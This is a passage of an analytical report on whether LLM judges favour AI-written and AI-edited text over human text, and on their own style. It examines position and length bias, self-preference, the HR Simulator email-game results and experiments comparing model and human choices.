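# Do AI judges score AI-written and AI-edited text above human text, and do they favour their own style?

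## How AI judges score text, and what can bias them

A large language model (LLM, or "model" for short) is a program trained to predict text. It can write, edit and evaluate text, and a model used to evaluate text is called an LLM judge. LLM judges now grade student essays, screen job applications and help journals check papers. Because people also write with these models, judges often read text that a model wrote or edited. This report is about whether judges score such text above human text, and why.

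*Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (Nguyen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an email-writing game in which someone in human resources has to persuade a software engineer to return to the office. The engineer took the job on the promise of remote work and has just become a father. One player told him that "we are a very rigid company" and that it makes no exceptions for childcare. Anthropic's small model Claude 3.5 Haiku then rewrote the draft, congratulating him on his newborn son and adding, "I know balancing work and family can be challenging". Another model, rating tone on seven-point scales, scored the rewrite 5 points higher than the draft for empathy and 1.8 points higher for formality.

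If an LLM judge gave the rewrite a higher mark than the original draft, most people would probably agree, but we couldn't tell from the mark alone why the judge preferred it. The rewrite is kinder, may be longer, and has the warm, polished tone that models tend to produce. If the judge is Claude 3.5 Haiku, it also partly wrote the text it is scoring. Any of these could explain the higher mark. The result also wouldn't prove much about human writing in general, because some players wrote curtly out of annoyance after repeated failures.

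### Formats and kinds of text

An AI judge can score a text, pass or fail it, or choose between two texts. The format affects what a difference in results means.

AI judges' scores can be coarser than they look. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, asked three recent models to rate the writing in four of his own documents from 0 to 10, to one decimal place. All 10,944 scores fell between 2.5 and 6.8, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave one of three scores in 76% of its replies. An average shift of 0.2 points is therefore larger than it looks, and mostly reflects a change in how often the judge gives one of its common scores rather than another.

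A judge grading pass or fail receives a rubric that states what the text has to achieve. In one scenario of the email game, the message had to convince a new employee that he could not yet have a private office. The grade doesn't show by how much a text passed or failed, so if many drafts fall just short, a modest improvement to each can raise the pass rate a great deal.

Choosing between two texts (pairwise comparison) picks up subtle differences that separate scores may miss, as Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) noted in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They added that separate scores may drift when the judge model changes, but that the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates. Pairwise choices also don't show how large a difference is. If a judge picks the model text in 90% of pairs, the texts may differ greatly or only slightly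 but consistently.

There are three kinds of text: human-only text, written by a person; LLM-only text, written by a model; and hybrid text, a human draft that a model has rewritten or edited. Comparing a hybrid text with its own draft keeps the writer's purpose roughly fixed, so the difference reflects what the model changed. Comparing it with LLM-only text shows whether the human draft contributed anything.

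### Rival explanations of a higher score

At least six things could raise the score of model text, and several may act together.

| Explanation | Observation that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Better writing | Human readers who do not know the author prefer the model text as often as the judges do |
| Greater length | The lead shrinks when both texts are equally long, and padding alone raises a score |
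| Shared preference for model text | Judges from unrelated developers choose model text more often than human readers do, whichever model wrote it |
| Same-family preference | A judge gives extra credit to other models from its own developer or lineage, and unrelated judges do not |
| Self-preference | A judge rates its own model's text above other text of equal quality, and other judges do not |
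| Reaction to an authorship label | The score moves when the stated author changes and the words stay the same |

When judges score a text highly, better writing and a shared preference are the hardest explanations to tell apart, because all the judges agree under both. Adding more judges therefore does not help, and the evidence has to come from human readers or from what the text achieves. Same-family preference and self-preference are easier to test for, because one judge can serve as a check on another. Self-preference is a bias only where quality does not explain it, so a high rate of judges picking their own answers proves little by itself. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* that a judge that picks its own answer may be biased, correct, or both.

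### Position bias

These comparisons are valid only if the experimenter accounts for the order of the texts. Position bias is a judge's tendency to choose the text shown first, or the text shown second, regardless of content. It can create a false preference for model text if that text is always in the favoured position, and it can also hide a real preference.

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *AI AI Bias*, who had models choose between products and papers described by humans or by LLMs, give an example of the hiding. A judge takes the first text in 80% of comparisons. In the other 20% it goes by content, and there it picks the model text nine times out of ten. The experimenter shows each pair in both orders and averages the results. Out of 100 comparisons, position settles 80, and as the model text comes first in half of these, it wins 40. Content settles the other 20, of which the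 model text wins 18:

0.80 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.58

The published figure would be 58%, which looks like a mild preference, even though the judge favours model text 90% of the time when it decides on content. The same judge would have picked the model text 98% of the time if that text always came first, and 18% if it always came second. The example is realistic, since one judge in the product experiment, Llama-3-70b, picked the first option 83% of the time.

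Averaging over both orders stops position from favouring either text, but the pairs decided by position still pull the win rate towards 50%. Zheng and colleagues proposed a stricter rule, which counts a win only if the judge picks the same text in both orders and treats everything else as a tie. If position decides the same 80 pairs each time, those pairs become ties, and the model text wins 18 of the remaining 20, which recovers the 90%. However, the remaining pairs may be unusually easy to judge. In tests of six small models, *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) found position bias mostly in pairs of similar quality. A lightly edited draft and its original are likely to be such a pair.

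How much position bias current judges show depends on the test. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and asked judges to compare the two similar answers. GPT-4 gave the same verdict after the answers' order was swapped in 65% of cases, and Claude-v1 did so in 24%. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) reported a bias of 0.04 or less in five later models, on a scale that runs to 1. But it used pairs of identical texts, which even the 2023 judges called a tie, so its test is easy to pass.

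*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) provides better evidence of progress. Five LLM judges from 2026 hardly changed their verdicts when answers of differing quality swapped places. Results vary more across a wider range of judges. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured how far 21 judges were from choosing each place equally often. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.002 and Qwen 3 8B by 0.192, so Qwen chose one place about 69% of the time. Long texts seem to be harder. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.2 gave contradictory verdicts on 55.6% of the pairs in one dataset.

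The direction of the order effect also varies. On average, the judges in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, favoured the text shown first on every criterion and in every language. In *BayesJudge* (2026), by contrast, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 908 order-dependent verdicts on text summaries. It chose the second text both times in 794 of them and the first text both times in one. Experimenters therefore need to run both orders for each judge, because assuming a direction and correcting for it would be risky.

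### Length bias

Length bias is a preference for longer text beyond what its content merits. It matters here because models tend to write at length. In Laurito and colleagues' study, model-written abstracts were two to three times as long as the human ones until the prompt set a limit.

Zheng and colleagues tested whether AI judges favour longer answers, using 23 answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, then inserted the rephrased items above the originals. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version in 91% of cases, while GPT-4 did so in 9%.

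More recent results appear to conflict. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between difference in length and verdict, below 0.011 for all 21 judges. Soumik instead expanded answers to about 2.8 times their length, in pairs where an unbiased judge should have declared a tie. The share of verdicts for the longer text minus the share for the shorter was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B and +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4, which favoured the shorter text. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro were also among the 21 judges in the other study. The results most likely conflict because ordinary answers differ in many ways at once, so length explains little of the verdict, while Soumik's pairs differed in little besides length. A human draft and a wordier rewrite are more like Soumik's pairs.

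*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports a simpler pattern across fifteen judges, with a strong length bias in cheap models and none in the most capable. The paper advises testing each judge separately, and Soumik's data supports this, because Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model of its generation, does not fit the pattern. The test should also check whether a judge penalises length. Lukassen and colleagues padded the better answer as well as the worse one, because a judge that penalises padding will change its verdict only when the better answer is padded.

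Holding length equal is the obvious remedy, but limiting the length of the model text may remove substance along with padding. Longer texts are sometimes better because they are more complete. When Soumik cut answers short, all five judges chose the complete version in at least 88% of cases. If the model text still leads under the limit, length was not the whole explanation, but if the lead disappears, the cause could be the loss of either padding or substance.

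### The human baseline and its limits

People also tend to choose longer answers. *InspectorRAGet* (2024), which reanalysed the MT-Bench data, found that longer answers tended to win more often with both expert annotators and the LLM judge. *PRIMEAPE* compared judges with annotators and found that GPT-4o-mini favoured the longer response by 11.3 points more than people did, while Phi-4-mini favoured it by 2 points less.

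The same logic applies to model text. If a judge picks it in 80% of pairs, that needs no special explanation when human readers do the same, but there is a 30-point gap to explain when they pick it in only half. Soumik used this comparison on formatting. Two annotators preferred answers in markdown (a markup for headings, bold type and lists) to plain prose with the same content 57% of the time, while four of the five AI judges did so 73% to 97% of the time. The comparison used only two annotators and 30 pairs, so the direction of the gap is more reliable than its size.

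Human readers have to be kept from knowing who wrote each text, because authorship labels can bias them. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024), people could not tell human from AI text, yet they preferred text labelled "Human Generated", even when the label was wrong. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, measured the effect in 556 people, using passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau and imitations by GPT-4. Without labels, participants chose the GPT-4 version as the better match for a given style 55% of the time. The rate was 48% with correct labels and 62% with the labels swapped. For thirteen LLM judges, the rates were 49% without labels, 30% with correct labels and 64% with swapped labels, so the difference between correct and swapped labels was about two and a half times as large as for people.

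Labels that name an AI author therefore tend to lower the scores of model text, so they are a poor explanation for its high scores. Labels that point to the judge itself are an exception. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models rate sets of story elements on seven-point scales. The label "your own selection" raised ratings by 0.29 to 0.57 points over "another language model", regardless of which model had made the selection. File names can also affect scores. Popov found that all three of his judges marked 90 model-written texts 0.11 to 0.13 points lower when the file name credited a chatbot instead of a person. A blind test of a judge should also remove clues like these.

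Blind readers are an imperfect measure of quality. They prefer longer text, disagree with one another, and are rarely the text's intended audience. Laurito and colleagues used a small group of research assistants rather than real shoppers, called the result preliminary, and conceded that models might be better at choosing products. For the office email, the engineer's reaction would matter more than a bystander's. A gap between judges and readers shows that their preferences differ, but calling it a bias of the judge also assumes that the readers are closer to the truth.

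### The 2023 observation

MT-Bench, a 2023 benchmark, consists of 80 questions with follow-ups. Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences on it more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. That figure somewhat overstates the judges' performance because it includes agreement that would occur by chance. Norman and colleagues calculated that 85% agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to about 0.48 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

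Zheng and colleagues also compared the win rates of six models under LLM judges and under people. GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one. They called this possible effect "self-enhancement bias", after a term from social psychology, but did not claim to have established it. The judges also favoured some other models, GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and there was little data. They explained that a controlled test was hard to design because it is difficult to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality. The engineer's email has the same problem, since Claude's rewrite changed both tone and content.

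## Workplace emails written by people, by models and by both

The email to the software engineer comes from HR Simulator, a game that Nguyen and colleagues built to see how people and models handle awkward messages at work. The study covers more than 600 emails written by people, by models or by both for the same five tasks. Only LLMs judged whether an email succeeded, so the results show what LLM judges reward, but not whether a real engineer would have come back to the office.

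### How the game works

The player is a human resources officer at a fictional company. A colleague describes a problem by email, and the player writes to the employees involved.

| Scenario | Task | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tell Sam, a new engineer, that he cannot have a private office | Sam accepts it |
| 2 | Reconcile Emily and Mark, who have stopped cooperating on an advert | Both agree to work together, with no unresolved complaint |
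| 3 | Get Dave, who joined as a remote worker, back to the office | Dave agrees in writing to come in three days a week |
| 4 | Find out why Adam, a veteran database engineer, is unhappy | The emails touch on the real cause and offer a relevant remedy |
| 5 | Offer Jake, an investor's son, his job back on conditions | Jake acknowledges what went wrong and proposes concrete steps |

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, plays the employee. It writes a reply and, in most scenarios, adds the employee's private thoughts. In scenarios 4 and 5, the game also generates a short account of what happened next. GPT-4o then acts as the judge, reading all of this and passing or failing the attempt.

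An email therefore has to satisfy GPT-4o twice, first as the recipient and then as the judge. The recipient's instructions also contain conditions that the writer never sees. Dave accepts a good reason but resists arguments based on productivity. Mark cooperates only if the email meets four conditions, including a mention of cutting the advert's content. A well-written email can fail because it misses one of these conditions, so the pass rate partly measures how well the writer guesses them.

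Five models from 2024 and 2025 wrote emails from scratch and rewrote human drafts. They were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and two large Chinese models, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2.

### Pass rates under GPT-4o

| Writer, working alone | Emails that passed |
|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 54% |
| Qwen 3 | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 28% |
| People | 23.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 22% |

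As the judge, GPT-4o passed its own emails slightly less often than people's, and less than half as often as Kimi K2's. Self-preference therefore can't be the main reason the best models beat people here. GPT-4o could still slightly favour its own emails, because another judge might have passed even fewer of them.

The figures are also evidence against a simple preference for model text. In their abstract, Nguyen and colleagues compare 23.5% for people with 48–54% for only the two best models. The other three models did about as well as people, and the average for all five is 35%. If GPT-4o simply scored text higher for being written in a model's style, all five should have beaten people. A bonus for style could still have made up for weaker content in some of the models' emails.

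The human pass rate of 23.5% probably understates what a careful person in human resources would achieve. It is the share of attempts that passed, and players could try again after failing. Someone who succeeds on the fourth attempt adds one pass and three failures, a rate of 25%, despite solving the problem. Some attempts were also not serious, such as one in which the player told Sam, "don't worry about it bro, thats a you problem".

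Length is another possible explanation, since the models wrote longer emails than people did. To control for it, the researchers included lengths drawn from the human emails in the models' prompts. Kimi K2's pass rate fell to 30% and Qwen 3's to 14%. Taken alone, those drops suggest that length accounts for much of the models' success.

However, the human pass rate in this comparison is 6% rather than 23.5%. Limiting the length of model emails should not affect the human emails, and the paper does not explain the change. This run may have used different human emails or stricter judging. Stricter judging would also have lowered the models' pass rates, regardless of email length. Kimi K2's lead over people shrank from 30.5 points to 24, but the ratio of its pass rate to theirs grew from 2.3 to 5. The two best models still seem to lead at human-like lengths, but the run doesn't show how much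 length contributed to their lead. It also left out the rewritten emails, so it doesn't show whether length helped them.

### What rewriting does to tone

Nguyen and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash, a newer Google model, rate the empathy and formality of each paragraph from 1 to 7, and averaged the ratings for each email. Most model emails were both formal and empathetic, while human emails varied much more. Rewriting moved human drafts towards the models' usual tone and changed the most curt drafts the most. In scenario 2, for example, one player threatened to fire Emily and Mark. The rewrite opened with appreciation and was rated 4.2 points more formal than the draft.

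There is little evidence that these ratings match human ones. Two people and one model rated the same four emails. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.62 for empathy and 0.43 for formality. Four emails are too few to trust either number. The general direction is less in doubt, because appreciation is clearly warmer than a threat of dismissal.

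A further test used perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model, to see how familiar a model is with the blunt human style. A perplexity of 39 means the model is, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 39 equally likely next words or pieces of words. A small version of Qwen 3 had a perplexity of 39.0 on blunt human emails, those low in both empathy and formality, and 16.2 on other human emails. Its perplexity on its own attempts at the blunt style was about 2.4. Showing it examples of blunt human emails lowered the 39.0 to 10.8, still far above the figure for its own text.

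Some of this gap is unavoidable, since a model tends to generate words it assigns high probability. But a rewrite probably makes a human draft both kinder and easier for models to predict, and either change could raise its score. The test can't separate these two effects, partly because the researchers measured perplexity with Qwen but used GPT-4o as the judge.

### The hybrid advantage

A rewrite can improve a human draft without giving a hybrid advantage. Suppose 20 people write to Sam and 5 of their emails pass. A model given the same brief writes 20 of its own, and 8 pass. The model then rewrites the 20 human drafts. If 7 rewrites pass, rewriting has helped, but having the model write from scratch would have worked better. If 12 pass, the hybrid emails beat both the human and the model emails, so the combination has something neither writer supplied alone.

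Nguyen and colleagues found this second pattern in many but not all cases. It was clearest in scenario 1, where GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku each passed 40% of the time when writing to Sam on their own and nearly 100% of the time when rewriting a human draft. Among the stronger writers, Kimi K2 gained 25 points in scenario 2 and Qwen 3 gained 55 points in scenario 4. They call the benefits for strong writers "more modest", which fits Kimi K2's gain better than Qwen 3's. The advantage was weakest in scenario 5, the hardest.

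One of their explanations is that many human drafts had the right message in the wrong tone, which the model then corrected. That is plausible for the curt drafts, but it isn't obvious what a human draft would add that GPT-4o could not have produced without it. Sam's case is fairly simple, and the brief already contains the office policy and several arguments for it.

*Email in the Era of LLMs*, an abstract of the same study, states the claim more cautiously, saying that rewriting reliably improves on human-only emails and "can sometimes beat LLM-only". The results support that wording better than they support a general advantage for hybrid emails.

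### Feedback and second attempts

Part of the hybrid advantage may come from information that only the human players had. After each attempt, a player saw the judge's verdict and the employee's reply, usually with the employee's private thoughts. The instructions for Emily and Mark tell GPT-4o to explain what would win them over, in enough detail for the player to improve the email. In scenario 4, the account of what happened next must include a subtle hint about the real problem. Nguyen and colleagues describe no such feedback for models writing alone.

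This matters most in Scenario 4, where the task is to discover what is bothering Adam. He complains about workload, noise and the office temperature, but the underlying problem, which he doesn't recognise, is the working style of his young colleagues. A player who has exchanged several messages with him may have worked this out. If that player's draft mentions the clash, the model rewriting it doesn't have to discover the problem itself. Qwen 3's gain of 55 points in this scenario could be largely due to this extra information.

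This explanation works less well for scenario 1, where little is hidden. But even there, players could read Sam's private reaction to one email before writing the next.

The emails also differ in how much work went into them. A hybrid email is a draft plus a revision, while the paper describes no revision step for the model-only emails. Two extra conditions would help explain the hybrid emails' advantage. In one, models would revise their own first drafts, which would show how much of the gain comes from revision alone. In the other, models would get the same replies and hints that people received. If the hybrid emails still scored higher, the human drafts would be contributing something beyond the extra revision and information.

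### Other judges and the headroom effect

GPT-4o is an old judge, so Nguyen and colleagues repeated the analysis with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 Fast, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Two findings held under every judge. The strongest models beat people overall, and rewriting a human draft improved on the draft. Whether the rewrite also beat the model's own email depended on the judge, the scenario and the writer. These are some of the largest gains the researchers mention:

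| Judge | Writer | Scenario | Model alone | Rewriting human drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1 | 40% | nearly 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 5 | 10% | 62.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4 | 10% | 40% |
| GPT-5.2 | Qwen 3 | 3 | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | 5 | 0% | 18.75% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Kimi K2 | 5 | 10% | 25% |

The researchers see a "headroom" effect in these results. Rewriting helps most where the model does badly alone, because there is more room to improve. A writer that already passes 90% of the time can gain at most 10 percentage points, so a small gain is weak evidence that human drafts are useless to it.

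Chance would also tend to produce headroom in small samples. The figures 62.5% and 18.75% equal 10 out of 16 and 3 out of 16, which suggests about sixteen rewrites for each writer in that scenario. The model-only figures would fit ten emails each. A model whose true pass rate is 30% has about a 15% chance of getting one or no passes in ten emails. After such a low score, its separately scored rewrites will probably look like a big improvement even if rewriting adds nothing.

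If those sample sizes are right, some of the gains are much more convincing than others. If rewriting made no difference, a gap as large as the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku in scenario 5 would appear about 1% of the time, and one as large as GPT-4o's rise from 0% to 18.75% would appear about 20% of the time. With five writers, five scenarios and four judges, there are 100 such comparisons, so we should expect a few large gaps by chance. The pattern across all of them is better evidence than any single row, and the researchers describe that pattern as uneven.

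The new judges may not be fully independent of GPT-4o either. The researchers describe the reruns as post-hoc analyses with different judges, so GPT-4o may still have written the employees' replies. If so, each new judge's assessment depended partly on GPT-4o's responses to the email.

### Tact as an explanation

Nguyen and colleagues then looked at tact, rather than tone, to explain why hybrid emails did so well with GPT-4o. They define tact as handling a situation without saying too much or creating problems for later. They wrote a separate scoring guide for each scenario, and Gemini 3 Flash rated the emails from 1 to 7. In scenario 1, a tactful email briefly explains the policy and talks about the value of working together. A tactless one oversells the office, offers gimmicks such as noise-cancelling headphones, or mentions Sam's higher salary.

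They suggest that GPT-4o prefers a moderate amount of tact, and that rewriting a human draft happens to produce that amount. For scenario 1, they put GPT-4o's preferred range at 3.17 to 3.83.

| Emails in scenario 1 | Average tact | Position relative to the range |
|---|---|---|
| Human-only | 3.04 | 0.13 below |
| Qwen 3 alone | 3.28 | inside |
| Kimi K2 alone | 3.50 | inside |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku alone | 4.28 | 0.45 above |
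| Claude 3.5 Haiku rewriting | 3.89 | 0.06 above |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 4.79 | 0.96 above |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash rewriting | 4.01 | 0.18 above |

Claude and Gemini wrote more tactful emails on their own than when they worked from a human draft. If the explanation is right, the human draft helped by making their emails blunter.

The paper states that the rewritten emails fall within the range, but by its own numbers both averages are slightly above it. This is a minor slip, since the rewrites are clearly closer to the range than the model-only emails, which might explain why they beat them. A bigger problem is that distance from the range can't explain why Gemini's rewrites also beat the human drafts they came from, because the drafts were closer to it (0.13 points away, against 0.18 for the rewrites). Something else, such as tone, would have to explain that. Averages can also mislead,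 because a mixture of very blunt and very salesy emails could average out near the range even if few of them were in it.

The reasoning is also partly circular, because the preferred range comes from the emails that GPT-4o ranked highest, and those may include hybrid emails. If GPT-4o ranked the hybrids highly for a reason other than tact, such as their length or familiar wording, the preferred range would still be close to the hybrids' tact scores.

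The explanation also leaves out some of the most important cases. The tact comparison does not cover GPT-4o as a writer, although GPT-4o had one of the largest gains in scenario 1. Qwen 3 gained 55 points in scenario 4, where its own emails were already within the preferred range. Tact may have played a part in scenario 1, but the evidence is correlational and doesn't extend well to the other scenarios.

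### Stronger judges prefer subtler emails

Tact is a better description of how judges differ. For each scenario, Nguyen and colleagues took 66 emails: six by people, six by each of the five models and six rewrites by each model. A judge compared each email with ten others drawn at random and chose the one in each pair that better achieved the goal. The researchers used these choices to rank the emails with the Elo system from chess.

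Every email starts with 1,500 points. Before a comparison, the system calculates the chance that email A will beat email B from their ratings:

chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

The winner then gains 32 points multiplied by the chance it had of losing, and the loser loses the same number. If the two emails were rated equally, the winner gains 16 points. An email rated 200 points higher than its opponent has a 76% chance of winning, so it gains only about 8 points for a win.

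The researchers then looked for emails that two judges had placed at least 20 positions apart. Most of these disagreements were between weaker and stronger judges, classed by their position on LM Arena, a public leaderboard built from people's votes. The emails that weaker judges favoured had an average tact score of 3.84, against 4.27 for those that stronger judges favoured. The gap was 0.16 points for emails placed at least 10 positions apart and 0.76 for those at least 30 apart. This suggests the difference is real, since random noise in the rankings would not make the gap grow in this way. The researchers call stronger judges' tendency to favour more tactful emails "emergent tact".

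The judges' stated reasons illustrate the difference. One email to Dave offered several kinds of help with childcare. GPT-4o praised how closely it addressed his family's needs, but Gemini 3 Flash objected that a private room with a crib made no sense for someone whose children were at home. In Sam's case, Grok 4 Fast praised a reminder of his higher salary, while Gemini 3 Flash called it condescending.

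Salary also shows the weakness of the tact measure. The scoring guide for scenario 1 gives the lowest possible mark to any mention of Sam's pay, which is what the weaker and stronger judges disagreed about. If the researchers wrote the guide after noticing this, the tact score only restates the disagreement and doesn't explain it. The colleague's brief also mentions the higher salary as part of the trade-off, so a writer who used it was following instructions. In scenarios 2 and 5, the tact scores did not separate the two groups of judges well.

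The researchers scored the emails for politeness and found that both groups of judges liked polite emails, so the split is about something narrower than politeness. They also had three models apply the tact guides, and the scores mostly correlated above 0.7, which shows that the guides are clear enough for models to apply consistently. It is still unknown whether people would find the same emails tactful.

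If stronger judges prefer more tact, the result for Sam's email may not last. Half of the emails that stronger judges favoured in scenario 1 scored above 4.25. The emails Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote on its own averaged 4.28, while its rewrites of human drafts averaged 3.89. Working from a human draft could therefore become a disadvantage with a stronger judge. The paper highlights some gains with the newer judges, but none are in scenario 1. This is compatible with the prediction but hardly confirms it.

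### Agreement among judges

Nguyen and colleagues also compared the pass and fail verdicts of seventeen models. Pairs of more capable judges tended to agree more, and the most capable pairs reached a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.5. The trend appeared whether they measured capability by leaderboard rating or by model size, although the sizes of several commercial models are estimates.

Alpha compares the disagreement between two judges with the disagreement that chance would produce:

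alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

If two judges each pass half of 100 emails at random, they will disagree on about 50. An alpha of 0.5 means they disagree half as often, on about 25. If each judge passes only a quarter of the emails, they would disagree on about 38 by chance, and on about 19 with an alpha of 0.5. So the best judges agree on most emails but still give opposite verdicts on roughly one in four or five.

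The researchers interpret the trend as a sign that models are developing shared norms, which may differ from human ones. That could be true, but a more ordinary explanation is that weak judges make more random mistakes, which lower agreement. Agreement will therefore rise as judges improve, even if all they share is a better grasp of the task. The game has no correct answers or human verdicts that could distinguish between the two explanations.

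Studies of tasks with correct answers show that judges do share mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine judges on about 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, whereas independent mistakes would have produced less than one such case. The paper converts this overlap into an effective number of independent judges, using the number of judges k and the average correlation r between their errors:

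effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found a lower average correlation of 0.21 in their main group of ten judges, which makes the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Errors overlapped more among the most accurate models they tested, including models from different companies. So better judgement can't explain all of the extra agreement between strong judges, at least on tasks like these.

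*HoWToBench* (2026), a benchmark of writing tasks, compared five LLM judges from before 2026 with human experts. Scores correlated at above 0.5 among the judges and at 0.67 among the experts. DeepSeek-V3's scores were closest to the experts' scores, while those of GPT-4o, the judge in HR Simulator, correlated very poorly with them.

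## Experiments that make models choose between human and model text

HR Simulator had no human verdicts to compare with those of its LLM judges. Laurito and colleagues did collect human verdicts in the experiments on product and paper choices mentioned earlier (final version in PNAS, July 2025). Models and people chose between the same pairs of texts, one written by a person and one by a model. The models usually picked the model text more often than people did, and the gap was very large for products.

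### Products, papers and films

The design comes from research on hiring. In a Swedish experiment, economists sent employers identical job applications under Swedish-sounding and Arab-sounding names. Laurito and colleagues varied the style of the prose instead, which is a less obvious signal than a name.

The experiment used 109 products from an e-commerce site, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. The human texts were the seller's description, the paper's abstract and a plot summary from Wikipedia. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B each wrote a competing text for every item. The same five models then chose between the human and model texts, so each one judged its own texts and those of the other four.

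The models that wrote the text got different source material for products, papers and films. For products, GPT-4 first reduced the seller's description to a list of features without sales talk, and the model wrote from that list. For papers, the model read everything except the abstract and had to write one of roughly the same length as the human abstract. For films, it got only the title and year, so it had to recall the plot from its training. The human and model film summaries may therefore differ in content as well as style, and a judge could reasonably prefer the one with the more appealing plot.

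The judges had to choose an item rather than a text. The 2024 workshop version by Laurito and colleagues gives the wording for the product and paper tasks. In the product task, the judge advises a client and must pick one product, even if the options are "more or less functionally identical". In the paper task, the judge decides which of two papers belongs in a literature review. In the film task, the judge recommends one film to buy.

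| Item | Writer of the model text | Models choosing the model text | People choosing the model text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 89% | 36% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-4 | 78% | 61% |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% |
| Film summaries | GPT-4 | 70% | 58% |
| Film summaries | GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% |

The models' column averages the five judges. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, recalculated the results for each judge from the study's public data, mainly to test whether judges favour their own model. On products, all five judges chose the model's text more often than the human one, between 77% and 95% of the time for GPT-4's texts and between 55% and 76% for GPT-3.5's. People chose the human text more often.

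Every judge saw each pair in both orders, but position bias still masked some preferences, as in the earlier example. When Llama 3.1 70B judged its own product texts, position decided 72% of the pairs, and the model text won 63% of the choices overall. It must therefore have won about 96% of the pairs that content decided:

0.72 × 0.50 + 0.28 × 0.96 = 0.63

Some published shares are also unstable. In three runs of the same test, GPT-3.5 chose GPT-4's film summaries 54%, 66% and 70% of the time. It gave no clear answer in more than a fifth of its film comparisons, and Laurito and colleagues left those out.

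A later experiment tested newer models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, as shoppers. MediaCat's *AI shopping agents prefer bot-written copy, study finds* describes a simulated marketplace where the models chose among eight products, built by researchers at Columbia and Yale. One toilet paper listing gained more than 15% in market share when AI-generated text replaced the human-written copy. The gain isn't evidence of bias by itself, because better copy would also attract human shoppers.

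### What a forced choice can show

A forced choice shows which text a judge prefers, but not why. A judge could choose the model abstracts 78% of the time because they are clearer or merely because it favours their style. Laurito and colleagues therefore define bias as the difference between how often the judges choose the model text and how often people do when they don't know who wrote the texts.

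A gap is still hard to interpret, because people may simply be less consistent than models. Suppose GPT-4's abstract really is the better one in 78% of pairs, and the judge always notices. A reader notices in 40% of pairs and guesses in the rest:

0.40 × 0.78 + 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.61

In this example, the judge chooses the model abstract 78% of the time and the reader 61%, as in the study, although neither is biased. The same rate of guessing would turn 70% into 58%, the figures for GPT-4's film summaries. There is no evidence that the readers guessed this often, but the gaps between the judge's and the readers' choices for abstracts and films don't rule it out.

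On products, people and models did disagree about which text was better. Guessing can't explain the result, because it moves a share towards 50% and so couldn't turn an 89% preference for GPT-4's texts into a 36% one.

Laurito and colleagues recruited thirteen research assistants through an online job board to provide the human figures, and assigned six to each kind of item. With so few readers, individual taste matters a lot. If one of the six switched from always choosing the model text to always choosing the human text, the average share of choices for the model text would fall by about 17 percentage points.

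The assistants could also answer that they had no preference. In the 2024 version, Laurito and colleagues report that the assistants chose GPT-3.5's abstracts 114 times and the human abstracts 100 times, and had no preference 35 times. The reported share, 46%, is 114 divided by all 249 answers. Leaving out the undecided answers, as the researchers did for the models, gives 53%. The 29% for GPT-3.5's product texts also includes undecided answers in the total, and it appears unchanged in the final version. The human shares in the table are therefore probably a few points too low, which makes little difference for products but could account for much of the 11-point gap for GPT-3.5's abstracts.

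### The argument that this is discrimination

Laurito and colleagues argue that the judges' choices amount to discrimination against humans. They define discrimination as a consequential pattern of choices that correlates with the candidates' identity but not with anything else relevant to the choice.

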